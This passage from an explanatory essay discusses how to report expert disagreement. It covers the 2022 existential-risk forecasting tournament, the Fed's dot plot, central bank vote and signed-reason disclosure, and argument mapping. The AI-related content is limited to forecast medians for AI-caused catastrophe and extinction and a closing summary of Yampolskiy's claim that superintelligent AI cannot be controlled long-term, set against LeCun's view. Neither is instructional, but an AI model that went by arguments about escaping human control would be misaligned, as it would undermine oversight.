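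The organisers published the two groups' medians separately. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The figures for AI come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, which relays a report in *The Economist*. A "catastrophe" meant at least a tenth of humanity dying within five years.

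| Median forecast in 2022 for events by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts in the first two rows are the AI specialists. The experts' median estimate for AI extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', but the two groups were much closer on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological risks. This suggests that part of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is and had little to do with AI.

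These are historical forecasts. Participants stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has since improved faster than either group expected.

The organisers had expected debate to bring the groups together. Avital Morris, writing with the institute about its plans for future tournaments, reports that on the questions where participants disagreed most at first, including extinction caused by AI, they disagreed nearly as much at the end. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they had little risk of an embarrassing result. As evidence, it cites the strongest believers in AI risk, who made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how high other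 people's long-range forecasts would be.

Some participants had a simpler explanation. Commenting on the institute's announcement, they complained of slow written threads, hasty notes and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One had wanted to set up calls to dig into the disagreements. The tournament therefore shows that the disagreement survived months of this kind of discussion, but better discussion might still reduce it.

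The organisers also sorted people into the published groups by credentials rather than by their forecasts or reasons, so the groups weren't camps in the strict sense. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so the median for "experts" may partly reflect its outlook.

### What to put in the report

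Anyone reporting by camp first has to decide how to summarise each camp's forecasts. Suppose five members of a camp put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 5%. The median is 0.1%, which describes the typical member well. The mean is about 1.1%, almost all of it due to one person. A government calculating expected losses would get a figure 11 times as large from the mean, so the report should briefly explain its choice. When the camp is small, listing every forecast is even better.

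For a quantity, such as temperature or a date, each member of a camp has a whole probability distribution. Averaging these distributions within a camp is much easier to defend than averaging across camps, because members of a camp share a model and differ mainly about its parameters. The report should still show the full averaged distribution, since a median date of 2045 could come from members who are nearly sure of it or from members who consider 2035 and 2080 quite possible.

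Readers can easily mistake a confidence interval around a camp's median for the spread of its members' forecasts. The tournament's report gave 95% confidence intervals for its group medians on extinction, and the top of the superforecasters' interval was only about twice the bottom. One reader of the announcement thought this surprisingly narrow. Another explained that the interval described uncertainty about the group's median and didn't include each forecaster's own uncertainty. With four times as many members, such an interval would be about half as wide, even if the members disagreed as much as before. To show disagreement within a camp, a report should give the quartiles of the members' forecasts and put any interval around the median in a note.

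Very small probabilities need an extra warning, because the wording of the question can change them. In a survey of the public alongside the tournament, asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the answers by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the effect on the tournament's participants would be smaller, but nobody had tested this. Both groups answered the same questions, so the wording can't by itself explain the gap between them, but it could have moved both medians.

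Camp size belongs in the report, because a median of four people is less stable than a median of 80. But it is easy to end up weighting camps by their size, and those weights can be arbitrary. In the tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with only 19% of the superforecasters. If 100 people in each group all gave their group's median for AI extinction, the average would be 1.7%. After dropouts at those rates, 49 experts and 81 superforecasters would remain, and the average would fall to 1.4% without anyone changing their forecast.

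A report can discourage this reading by giving each camp a chart panel of the same size and explaining, next to any numbers, how participants were recruited. "Nine of the 12 people we invited" is harder to misread than "75% of experts".

Leaving out a pooled figure altogether is the purest option, but readers who see two medians will probably average them in their heads. It seems better to do the arithmetic for them with several different weights:

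| Weight on the experts | Weight on the superforecasters | Pooled chance of AI extinction by 2100 (2022 forecasts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.7% |

A table like this lets readers choose the weight themselves. If a government would pay for some precaution whenever the risk exceeded 1%, it would need to give the experts a weight of only about 24% to justify paying. Officials may find it easier to agree that the experts deserve at least that much weight than to agree on an exact weight or on which camp is right.

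Some experts will fit none of the camps, and a report should show them separately instead of forcing them into the nearest group. Morgan and Keith's chart had a row for every scientist, so readers could see the one who disagreed about climate sensitivity without anyone having to define a camp for that scientist alone.

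## The Federal Reserve's dot plot

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reports each official's view on interest rates separately, much as Morgan and Keith did with climate scientists. Four times a year it publishes a chart with one dot for each official, and investors study it for hints about future borrowing costs. Few charts of expert judgments get as much attention, so there is unusually good evidence on how people use this one and what goes wrong.

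### How the Fed makes the chart

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the Fed's target range for the federal funds rate, the interest rate that banks charge one another for overnight loans. When no seats are vacant, 19 officials attend its meetings: the seven members of the Fed's Board in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks. Only 12 vote at any one meeting, but all 19 can submit projections.

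The dots are part of a larger document, the Summary of Economic Projections. Each official projects economic growth, unemployment and two measures of inflation, one of which leaves out food and energy. In June 2026 the projections covered 2026 to 2028 and the "longer run", the level each figure would settle at if nothing else disturbed the economy.

Officials also project the federal funds rate for the end of each year. Each projection, shown as a dot, combines a forecast of the economy with a recommendation about policy. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains in its July *Monetary Policy Report* that each official assumes "appropriate monetary policy", meaning the policy that the official thinks would best achieve high employment and stable prices, as that official interprets those goals. An official who would prefer a rate of 4.4% but expects colleagues to settle on 3.6% should still answer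 4.4%.

The Fed began publishing quarterly projections in 2007 and added the rate dots in January 2012. According to Angry Bear's *Fed’s Summary of Economic Projections isn’t living up to its promises*, Ben Bernanke, who was chair at the launch, described the projections as a forecast, a provisional plan and an assessment of the economy's long-run features. The Fed also wanted to convince the public after the 2008 financial crisis that it had no immediate plans to raise rates, and the think tank Brookings considers the dots an effective way to send that signal. Fortune (2019) reported that Fed staff also explored a single consensus dot, but officials decided that so many people would struggle to agree on one.

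The dots are anonymous. The usual argument for this is that officials will be more candid if they don't have to defend a number in public or explain why it differs from the chair's. But it also means readers can't tell which dots belong to voting members, or which official has the best record.

Nor can a reader match an official's rate projection with the same official's inflation projection, because the Fed publishes a separate chart for each variable. Here are two invented committees whose members have the same inflation projections:

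| Official | Inflation | Rate in committee A | Rate in committee B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4% | 4.125% | 4.125% |
| Sam | 4% | 4.125% | 3.625% |
| Tess | 3% | 3.625% | 4.125% |
| Uma | 3% | 3.625% | 3.625% |

Both committees would publish identical charts, with two officials at each inflation figure and two at each rate, so readers couldn't tell from the charts which committee they were looking at. In committee A, the officials who expect more inflation want higher rates. Inflation is therefore a plausible crux, and the next few inflation reports might settle the argument. In committee B, Ruth and Sam expect the same inflation and still want different rates. They may disagree about unemployment, or about how much inflation to tolerate. Better inflation data won't help them much, so inflation is a poor crux for their committee.

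### The June 2026 dots

In June 2026 the target range was 3.50% to 3.75%. The Fed plots the midpoint of each official's preferred range, so a dot at 3.625% meant no change by the end of the year. Eighteen officials submitted projections, but the new chair, Kevin Warsh, did not.

| Rate at the end of 2026 | Change from June | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| 3.375% | One quarter-point cut | 1 |
| 3.625% | None | 8 |
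| 3.875% | One quarter-point rise | 3 |
| 4.125% | Two rises | 5 |
| 4.375% | Three rises | 1 |

With 18 dots, the median is the average of the middle two, which are at 3.625% and 3.875%. That makes the median 3.75%, which the Fed published as 3.8%. No official submitted that figure, which lies between the projections of the nine who wanted to hold or cut rates and those of the nine who wanted to raise them. A reader who saw only "3.8%" might have concluded that the committee was leaning slightly toward a rise, when it was evenly split on whether to raise rates.

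The Fed's release also gives a "central tendency", which leaves out the three highest and three lowest projections. For the dots above, it runs from 3.625% to 4.125%, which matches the published 3.6% to 4.1% after rounding. The published full range, 3.4% to 4.4%, also matches the dots. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) counted one official for a cut, eight for no change and nine for at least one rise, six of whom wanted more than one. These figures would all be the same if the top six dots had split three and three between 4.125% and 4.375%, instead of five and one, so even a fairly full summary can't replace the dots.

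Warsh declined to answer, and this affected the committee's headline number, the median, more than one missing answer in 19 normally would. With a 19th dot, the median would have been the tenth dot instead of the average of the middle two. The published median would have been 3.6%, meaning no change, if Warsh had chosen 3.625% or less, and 3.9%, meaning one rise, if he had chosen 3.875% or more.

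It would be a stretch to call the two groups of nine officials separate camps, because the line between them is the current interest rate and the officials above it are spread over half a percentage point. An official who wants one rise is as close to those who want none as to those who want two. Finding out whether the nine who wanted higher rates shared a view of the economy would require their other projections, matched to their dots.

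### How markets react

*How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (2026), whose authors include Thomas King and Stefania D'Amico, found that when the median dot unexpectedly rises by a quarter of a point, investors raise their own expectations by much less. They would raise them by the full quarter point if they treated the median dot as a promise. The New York Fed issued the study as staff report 1204, and the Chicago Fed published it as a letter.

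For each release from September 2015 to June 2026, the study measured the surprise, which is the difference between the published median and the median that market participants had predicted in a survey beforehand. It then estimated the interest rate investors expected from the prices of financial contracts whose payouts depend on future rates. When the median was 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point) higher than predicted, expected rates rose by only about 5 basis points that day. The result was almost the same for price changes in a 30-minute window around the release, so the chair's press conference later that day probably doesn't explain it.

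Investors could be reacting to what officials think about the economy or to how officials would respond to it. To separate these, the study controlled for surprises in the growth and inflation projections. The effect of the rate surprise fell only slightly, from 0.23 to 0.20 basis points for each basis point of surprise. This suggests that investors mostly learn about the committee's reaction function, meaning how it would set rates in given economic conditions. They can infer part of that function from the dots even though the chart gives no reasons.

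The rest of the adjustment comes later. The study estimates that after a 25-basis-point surprise about the rate two years ahead, market expectations rise by about 18 basis points within roughly two quarters. It estimates that the actual rate also ends up about 18 basis points higher than investors first expected. The dots therefore seem to contain information that investors are slow to absorb. But the estimate for the actual rate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval about 40 basis points wide.

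The difference between a median of 3.625% and one of 3.875% is 25 basis points, so by the same-day estimate, Warsh's choice about his dot in June 2026 might have moved expected rates by about 5 basis points that day. This effect is modest, but investors would probably have given extra attention to a dot they could trace to the chair.

The study tested whether investors respond less to a surprising median when officials disagree more, measuring disagreement by the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of the dots. The size of the gap made hardly any difference. This is somewhat discouraging for anyone who hopes that publishing disagreement will make readers more careful with the headline number.

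However, the test didn't measure whether a wider spread makes investors less certain about future rates, which could happen without changing the rate they expect on average. The quartile gap is also a poor measure of whether officials are split into camps. In June it was half a percentage point, from 3.625% to 4.125%, and it would have been the same if nine officials had chosen each of those figures and nobody had chosen anything in between.

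### Promises, errors and missing reasons

Critics of the dots worry most that officials will feel bound by them. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed’s Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless*, argue that publishing a rate projection gives officials an incentive to vote for it later, even when newer data have discredited it. Mahedy (2026), in *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting*, agrees that officials were becoming cornered by their published forecasts but thinks Warsh has managed the change badly.

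The most specific evidence comes from Jon Hilsenrath, a visiting scholar at Duke University, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) in *美联储审视点阵图，学者建议改用12个月滚动预测*. He counted 39 major turning points in Fed policy since quarterly projections began in 2007. About two-thirds came in the last months of the year, compared with 32% over roughly the previous 20 years. Investors mostly watch projections for the end of a calendar year, so officials who want to match them may act as the deadline approaches. In September 2025, for example, the median projection implied 75 basis points of cuts by the end of the year, including one made that day. The Fed delivered exactly that total, even though a government shutdown later disrupted the economic data.

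This fits the critics' story but doesn't prove it, since the cuts may have been sensible anyway. The count also begins about four years before the rate dots, so the dots can't explain the early part of the change, and someone has to judge what qualifies as a major turning point. The market study can't settle the question either. It found that rates tend to move the way the dots point, which would happen whether officials had good foresight or stubbornly kept to their projections.

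The Fed's wording gives officials plenty of room to change their minds, and the small market reaction suggests that investors understand this. But Brookings notes that people often read the median as a strong indication of the Fed's plans, even though successive chairs have warned against it. Newspaper headlines about the dots may therefore make it harder for officials to change course, even if traders understand that the dots aren't commitments.

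Critics also complain that the projections are inaccurate. The investment adviser TrendMacro calculates that only two of 46 three-year rate projections made since 2012 were right, and that the average error was 1.8 percentage points, over a period when the rate averaged only 2%. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thinks Warsh is probably right that the chart is more trouble than it's worth.

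An average miss of 1.8 points is large, but it is about what the Fed told people to expect. In December 2018 the median projection for the end of 2021 was 3.1%. An earlier Money and Banking post points out that the Fed's 70% confidence interval was plus or minus 2.4 points, or 0.7% to 5.5%. The pandemic then took the rate close to zero, below the whole interval. If the errors follow a normal curve, a 70% interval that wide implies an average miss of about 1.85 points. So the Fed didn't overclaim, at least in its detailed documents, but a three-year dot still isn't much use to someone choosing a mortgage.

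The inflation projections have a different problem. Steil and Schuster show that the median projection for two or three years ahead is almost always very close to 2%, the Fed's target. This is largely because the instructions have officials assume the policy they consider best, and few would choose a policy they expected to miss the target. In June 2026, when officials expected inflation of 3.6% for the year, their projections for 2028 all lay between 2.0% and 2.3%. Readers therefore can't learn from these figures how likely inflation is to stay high.

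The columnist Jonathan Levin, writing in Advisor Perspectives (2024), defends the chart by telling people to read the spread of the dots instead of the median. He argues that anyone who had followed the range since about December 2022 would have had roughly the right expectations for 2024. Reading the spread is better than treating the median as a promise, but the spread is a poor measure of uncertainty. It shows how far apart the officials' preferred paths are, and 18 people can agree closely and all be wrong. In June 2026 the dots for 2028 spanned one percentage point, from 2.9% to 3.9%, while the December 2018 interval for a rate three years ahead spanned nearly five points.

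The hardest complaint to answer is that the dot plot doesn't give reasons for the projections. Fed officials concede that it doesn't show how each person's view of jobs and inflation affects their rate projection. In Money and Banking's *Warsh's Communications Dilemma*, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz point out that an official with a high dot might expect stronger growth or higher inflation, might have a different idea of the normal interest rate, or might respond more forcefully to the same outlook.

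Cecchetti and Schoenholtz still want to keep the dots, because the projections let outsiders hold the Fed to account. Inflation excluding food and energy rose from 1.4% in December 2020 to 3.5% by mid-2021. The median projection rose later, and the Fed didn't raise rates until March 2022. Critics can show this failure only because the Fed published its officials' projections at each step. Without the dots, investors would still try to guess the committee's intentions, but from speeches.

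### Proposed repairs

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz propose publishing a table with a row for each official, showing that person's projections for the interest rate, inflation, unemployment and growth. This would show whether the real committee looks more like committee A or committee B. It would take very little extra work, because the Fed already collects the information and releases it after five years. They would also name the official in each row, which the Fed now does only after ten years.

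Linking and naming are separate reforms, and linking seems easier to justify. It would supply much of the missing reasoning without making each official publicly accountable for a number. It would weaken anonymity a little, since analysts could compare an unusual row with officials' speeches and guess whose it was. Naming would let the public give more weight to officials with good records, and Levin expects naming would also discourage people from submitting stale projections. But officials may find it harder to abandon a projection published under their name, which would worsen the problem that worries Warsh.

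Even linked dots show only the future each official considers most likely. Suppose Vera and Walt both project a rate of 3.625%, so their dots coincide. If an oil shock pushed inflation to 5% and unemployment to 6%, Vera would raise the rate to 4.625% to fight inflation, while Walt would cut it to 2.625% to protect jobs. Their dots don't show this large disagreement, but asking them about an oil shock would. Publishing answers to such questions would give investors conditional forecasts to use when conditions changed.

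Versions of this idea differ mainly in who is responsible for the answers. Bernanke would have the Fed's staff publish one consistent forecast, along with scenarios showing how policy might respond if the economy took another course. Michael Bordo, Andrew Levin and Mickey Levy would have the committee itself draw up the scenarios. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz would publish the spread of individual officials' responses. A staff forecast would be easier to keep consistent, but no policymaker would be responsible if it proved wrong. It also wouldn't reveal that Vera and Walt disagree, so the individual responses are clearly better for showing disagreement.

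Hilsenrath proposes a simpler fix, replacing the fixed year-end with a date 12 months after each release, so that the March projections would run to the following March and the June ones to the following June. The horizon for the current year now shrinks with each release. By September, the year-end dot covers only a couple more meetings and is easy to mistake for a commitment. In December, the year-end is only about two weeks ahead, and the market study found that the median for that date never surprised anyone.

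A rolling horizon would remove the common deadline but make successive releases harder to compare. Between March and June 2026, the median projection for the end of the year rose from 3.4% to 3.8%. The rise was a clear sign that officials' views had shifted, but only because both projections were for the same date. The Fed could keep that comparison by publishing both rolling and fixed-date projections.

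Another proposal, from a Purdue University article, would replace the dots with probabilities. Officials would divide the possible outcomes into intervals and give a probability for each, as experts do in other elicitations. Currently, they report only whether their uncertainty about growth, unemployment and inflation is higher than, lower than or similar to that of the past 20 years. The article suggests combining the answers into one distribution, with the aim of drawing attention away from the median dot. It would be better to publish the 19 distributions as well, since a combined curve can't show who disagrees with whom.

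### Warsh's refusal and the 2026 review

At his confirmation hearing in April 2026, Warsh told senators that he didn't believe in forward guidance, the practice of telling the public where rates are likely to go, and that he shouldn't be previewing future decisions. For his first meeting as chair, in June, he encouraged his colleagues to submit their projections as usual but withheld his own, citing his "long-held views" on the exercise as currently structured.

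He argues that published projections lock policymakers into a path and slow their response to new data. He also thinks the Fed's near-term forecasts are falsely precise. At the June press conference he played down his colleagues' dots, joking that they had submitted them with pencils that had big erasers. If officials feel that free to change their minds, the lock-in problem is smaller than he has suggested.

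In June, Warsh also announced a task force of Fed staff and outside experts to review the Fed's communications, including the dot plot. He said he wouldn't be surprised to see a new framework by the end of the year. The task force's members include Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, which in November published a baseline forecast with two alternative scenarios. The September chart also had 18 dots because Warsh again withheld his projection.

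The review was still unfinished on 30 November, although Hilsenrath expected the task force to send Warsh its recommendations soon. On 19 November, Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, had said that she saw limited value in giving a direct path for rates in ordinary times, and that she wanted the Fed to explain how officials would respond to changes in the economy. This is close to what the supporters of scenarios want.

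The clearest sign of change so far is the 2027 meeting schedule, which the Fed revised on 12 November. It now has seven meetings with rate decisions and, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Sets Seven Rate Votes for 2027, Reserves October for Strategy* (2026), an eighth for discussing strategy. It no longer has the asterisks that marked the March, June and September meetings as ones with economic projections. The Fed hasn't announced that it will stop publishing the dots. The next set would normally come out with the rate decision on 9 December 2026.

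## Central bank votes and signed explanations

The dot plot gives numbers without names or reasons. Other central banks attach names to their officials' choices, ask officials to explain them, or do both. Economists have studied what outsiders learn from such disclosure and how it changes the meetings.

### What five central banks disclose

| Central bank | Individual votes | Individual reasons |
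|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve | Named | A phrase on what each dissenter wanted, then a full transcript after five years |
| Bank of England | Named | A signed paragraph from every member |
| Riksbank (Sweden) | Named | Minutes that attribute the discussion to each speaker |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | A count without names | Minutes that give both sides' arguments without names |
| European Central Bank | None | A summary of the discussion without names |

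At the Fed, committee members vote on the current interest rate, while the "dots" show where individual officials project rates will be later. In June 2026 nine officials projected at least one rise by the end of the year, but in July only three committee members wanted to raise rates immediately, according to Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England keeps interest rates on hold at 3.75 per cent* (2026). Some of the nine may have wanted to wait, and others may not have had a vote.

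The European Central Bank has a particular reason to keep individual votes secret, because the heads of the euro countries' national central banks sit on its council and named votes could expose them to pressure from home. *Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy* (Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal, 2012) suggests publishing the vote count without names in such cases.

Australia adopted that compromise in 2025, after an independent review recommended it in 2023. In June, Reuters (2025) reported that the government and the bank were leaning towards publishing a count only when the board hadn't reached consensus. The board made the final decision in July and announced it in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement by the Monetary Policy Board*, which also gave the first count, six in favour and three against. The Australian Treasury's *RBA Statement on the Conduct of Monetary Policy and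 Statement of Expectations* (2025) explains that the government wanted a more transparent and accountable bank.

A vote count alone doesn't show what the dissenters wanted. "Three against" could mean three people who wanted a cut, three who wanted a rise, or a mixture. The minutes later showed that the minority wanted a cut, while the majority preferred to wait for confirmation that inflation was slowing, according to investingLive's *Reserve Bank of Australia July meeting minutes*. But without names, readers can't tell whether the same people dissent repeatedly. The board split again in March 2026, as Trading Economics' *RBA Defers Rate Cut as Inflation Outlook Unclear* notes, and the dissenters may or may not have been the same three.

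The Bank of England has gone furthest in the other direction. Its nine-member Monetary Policy Committee used to publish its votes about two weeks after each decision. Since August 2015 it has published them with the decision, according to the exchange operator CME Group. In November 2025 it added a signed paragraph from each member. *Monetary Policy Press Conference* (Bailey, 2025) presented this as part of the Bank's response to a review by Ben Bernanke. In *Evolving UK monetary policy in an evolving world* (Pill, 2025), the Bank's chief economist argued that members should have space to explain their votes because they are individually accountable to Parliament for them.

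### Same vote, different reasons

The first set of signed paragraphs showed that committee members can cast the same vote for different reasons. In November 2025 the committee voted 5–4 to keep Bank Rate, its main interest rate, at 4%. Four of the five who voted to hold were worried that high inflation would persist. The fifth, Governor Andrew Bailey, found the case for weaker inflation more convincing and expected more cuts. He voted to hold because the encouraging inflation data covered only one month and he wanted to see more, as he explained in the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025).

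Bailey's outlook was therefore closer to that of Sarah Breeden and Dave Ramsden, who voted for a cut, than to that of Catherine Mann, who voted to hold and treated persistent inflation as the most likely outcome. Grouping members by their votes would have put Bailey, the governor, in the wrong camp. At the next meeting he voted for a cut, which passed 5–4, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary and Minutes, December 2025* (2025).

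Members also cite the staff research behind their views, so readers can see where members draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In November 2025, Ramsden cited an analysis of households' inflation expectations as a reason to think those expectations would have little effect on wages. Mann cited the same analysis when warning that high expectations could push up prices and wages further.

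By July 2026 a conflict in the Middle East had raised energy prices, and the committee voted 6–3 to hold the rate at 3.75%. The three dissenters all wanted 4%, but their explanations in the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026) differ. Megan Greene wasn't sure which scenario would occur, and argued that raising rates too early and correcting course would do less harm than acting too late. For Mann, the main change since the previous meeting was the collapse of an agreement between the United States and Iran. Pill was more concerned that structural changes in the British economy would lead workers and firms to slowly try to catch up with past price rises. A lasting peace would have removed much of Mann's reason for a rise but probably not much of Pill's.

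Some members also indicated what might change their minds, so the paragraphs are a rough source of cruxes. The six who voted to hold were watching for second-round effects, in which a jump in prices leads workers to seek higher pay and firms to raise their own prices. Swati Dhingra expected to learn more about 2027 pay late in the year. Ramsden would consider a rise if the risks to inflation materialised, and further cuts if they faded.

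In November 2026 all nine members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee wanted higher rates. Popowicz (2026), in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*, reported an 8–1 vote. The dissenter wanted a bigger rise, to 4.25%, though the count alone could suggest that one member opposed any rise. Although there was still little evidence of second-round effects, the committee acted mainly because energy prices had risen further and the economy had been stronger than expected, as it explained in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026).

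So someone who had watched only for second-round effects would not have seen the change coming. The members hadn't necessarily been inconsistent. In July Clare Lombardelli had said that "persistently higher energy prices", among other things, might require a response. But none of the six had given a threshold, such as a level of pay growth that would justify a rise, so nobody can check whether their conditions were met.

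### Do votes predict later decisions?

Petra Gerlach-Kristen devised the standard test in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?* (2004), which used Bank of England votes from 1997 to 2002. The test measures skew, the average of the rates members voted for minus the rate the committee chose. In November 2025 the committee chose 4%, with five members voting for it and four for 3.75%. The average vote was 3.89%, so the skew was −0.11 percentage points. If dissent is informative, the committee should be more likely to cut rates at its next meeting after a negative skew and to raise them after a positive one.

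Gerlach-Kristen found that it did, and Horváth and colleagues repeated the test in five countries. Their British data ran from June 1997 to February 2009. The Czech, Polish and Swedish data covered roughly a decade each, and the Hungarian data less than four years. Disagreement was common everywhere except Sweden, where only 19% of votes were split, compared with 59% in Britain and 70% in Hungary.

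Their statistical model estimates how skew changes the probabilities of a cut, no change or a rise, with separate categories for large moves. Skew could predict rates merely because it reflects what everyone already knows, so the model controls for the previous rate change, since central banks tend to move in the same direction several times in a row. It also controls for the gap between 12-month and 3-month market interest rates on the day before the votes came out, which reflects what investors already expected. Even with both controls, skew helped predict the next decision in all five countries.

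The size of the improvement is clearest for Poland, where adding skew to the two controls raised the fit from 0.23 to 0.33. Zero on this scale means that a model does no better than using the average frequency of each outcome. The gain is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

In a simpler check, Horváth and colleagues took the meetings where the committee left rates unchanged and at least a quarter of members dissented, and counted how often the committee moved rates in the dissenters' direction at the next meeting.

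| Country | Next decision went the dissenters' way |
|---|---|
| Sweden | 80% |
| Czech Republic | 71% |
| Hungary | 67% |
| Poland | 64% |
| United Kingdom | 54% |

The British figure should be compared with how often rates normally rise, not with the 50% of a coin toss. If rates normally rose after only one meeting in ten, for example, a signal that correctly predicted a rise 54% of the time would be very informative.

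Recent British votes show that dissent gives some idea of where a committee is heading, but that a shock such as a war can change the outcome. In November 2025 four members voted for a cut, and the committee cut at its next meeting. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (2026) records another 5–4 split, with four members again wanting a cut. The skew was again −0.11. But the Middle East conflict began at the end of that month, and in March all nine members voted to hold. The three votes for a rise in July 2026 would also count as a miss, because the rise came in November, not at the next meeting in September.

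*Predicting Bank of England's asset purchase decisions with MPC voting records* found that when a minority voted for the Bank to buy more assets, the Bank was more likely to increase its purchases at the next meeting.

A vote split seems to be informative even without names. For several years the Czech central bank published the split without saying who was on each side, and skew still predicted its decisions. This is only one country's experience, but it makes sense because skew doesn't depend on who cast which vote.

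### How publicity changes the discussion

Publishing what people think may change what they are willing to say. The best evidence comes from the Fed, where officials knew that staff taped their meetings to help write the minutes, but most didn't know that staff also kept typed transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed revealed in 1993 that the transcripts existed and agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare meetings where officials thought they were speaking privately with later ones where they knew the public would eventually read their words.

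Ellen Meade and David Stasavage made this comparison in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They used the opinions officials voiced in the discussion as well as their formal votes, since officials sometimes argue against a proposal and then vote for it. Meade and Stasavage found that officials became less willing to voice disagreement once they knew about the transcripts. As with any before-and-after comparison, other changes could have contributed to the result. If the economy had become easier to interpret after 1993, officials might have disagreed less anyway.

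Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat dealt with this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018) by comparing newer officials with experienced ones. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more, while changes in the economy should affect everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that newcomers went from citing five statistics per speech to citing nine, while veterans went from five to six. The veterans' increase of one suggests how much newcomers would have changed anyway, so the estimated effect of the extra pressure on newcomers is three. This works only if nothing else changed for newcomers alone.

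The study measured the discussion with software that groups words which tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each speech deals with each topic. After 1993, newcomers covered more topics and used more data when discussing the economy, which suggests they were better prepared. When the discussion turned to policy, they took less part in the back-and-forth and sounded more like the chair, Alan Greenspan, which suggests conformity.

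Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity, because newcomers' remarks had more influence on what their colleagues later discussed. But more influence on the discussion doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Conformity is also more harmful to a panel whose purpose is to report disagreement than to a committee that has to agree on a rate.

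The recent complaint in Britain is almost the opposite. In April 2026 the Bank of England replaced its single central forecast with three scenarios. Pill argued in June that this had encouraged members to focus on their own views, each with a matching scenario, and somewhat less on the committee's collective view. Greene and Alan Taylor had made similar remarks the week before, according to Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England economist critiques new forecasting strategy* (2026). By July the Bank was publishing a central projection again, along with two scenarios. Pill blamed the scenarios, not the signed paragraphs, but signed paragraphs could plausibly have the same effect, because a member who simply agrees with a colleague has little to write.

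### Choices for an expert panel

Names are most useful when the same people answer repeatedly. According to figures in *Can MPC voting history predict next interest rate move?* (Rickman, 2026), by July 2026 Mann had voted for a cut at only one of 40 meetings and Dhingra at 17 of 32, so a vote for a rise is more surprising from Dhingra than from Mann. A panel can keep most of this information without naming anyone by giving each expert the same code in every round. Readers could then see that Expert 7 always gives the highest estimate, or has just changed their estimate for the first time.

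Codes only partly protect experts in a small field, where they may recognise one another's arguments. But the main British reason for using names is weak here, because outside experts don't answer to Parliament for a decision. It seems reasonable to use codes by default and let experts sign if they want to.

Delaying publication gives candour only limited protection. Publishing the Fed's transcripts changed how officials spoke, even with a five-year delay. In Poland, votes came out at least six weeks after the meeting but still contained information about the next decision, and Horváth and colleagues infer that members put in the same effort whether publication was quick or slow. Collecting each expert's forecast and reasons privately before any discussion, as SHELF does with its first judgments, protects better against conformity. Organisers can then publish both the first and final answers,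 which also shows who changed their answer after hearing the others.

Written reasons are worth the extra work, since readers learned much more from Bailey's paragraph in November 2025 than from his vote. But the organisers should ask for more exact statements than the Bank of England does, such as "I would double my estimate if X happened by the end of 2027", so that readers can check them.

Central banks are a poor guide to expert elicitation in one important respect, because committee members choose the policy they are forecasting. When a committee splits 5–4, the minority can get its way by persuading one more member, which is part of why dissent predicts later decisions. An expert on AI risk who persuades another doesn't make a catastrophe any more or less likely. In the voting studies, committees often moved later toward the dissenters' position, but this doesn't mean that the dissenters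 understood inflation better.

Members also have reasons to choose their words for effect. As Pill explains, households and firms respond to what they expect the Bank to do, so signalling future policy is part of the job. A member may be trying to lower inflation by sounding determined to fight it. This makes the paragraphs harder to read as plain statements of belief. They also contain too few numerical forecasts to test whose beliefs were more accurate.

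## Mapping the arguments behind the forecasts

The Bank of England's signed paragraphs give each member's reasons, but readers have to work out for themselves where members' reasoning conflicts. An argument map shows them where. As *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning* explains, the links in an argument map are logical, with one claim serving as a reason to believe or doubt another. A mind map may look similar, but it links any ideas that go together.

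### Building a map from one argument

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that controlling superintelligent AI is like building a perpetual motion machine. He said it would require writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance because human existence is at stake. On another episode, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that such risks are overstated and manageable. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks both arguments into premises, and the map below adapts that breakdown.

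The mapmaker starts by writing the conclusion as a full sentence that someone could deny. LeCun, for example, would deny the sentence "People can't keep superintelligent AI under control in the long run." But he could accept that nobody can *guarantee* permanent safety and still expect things to go well, as most people do about air travel.

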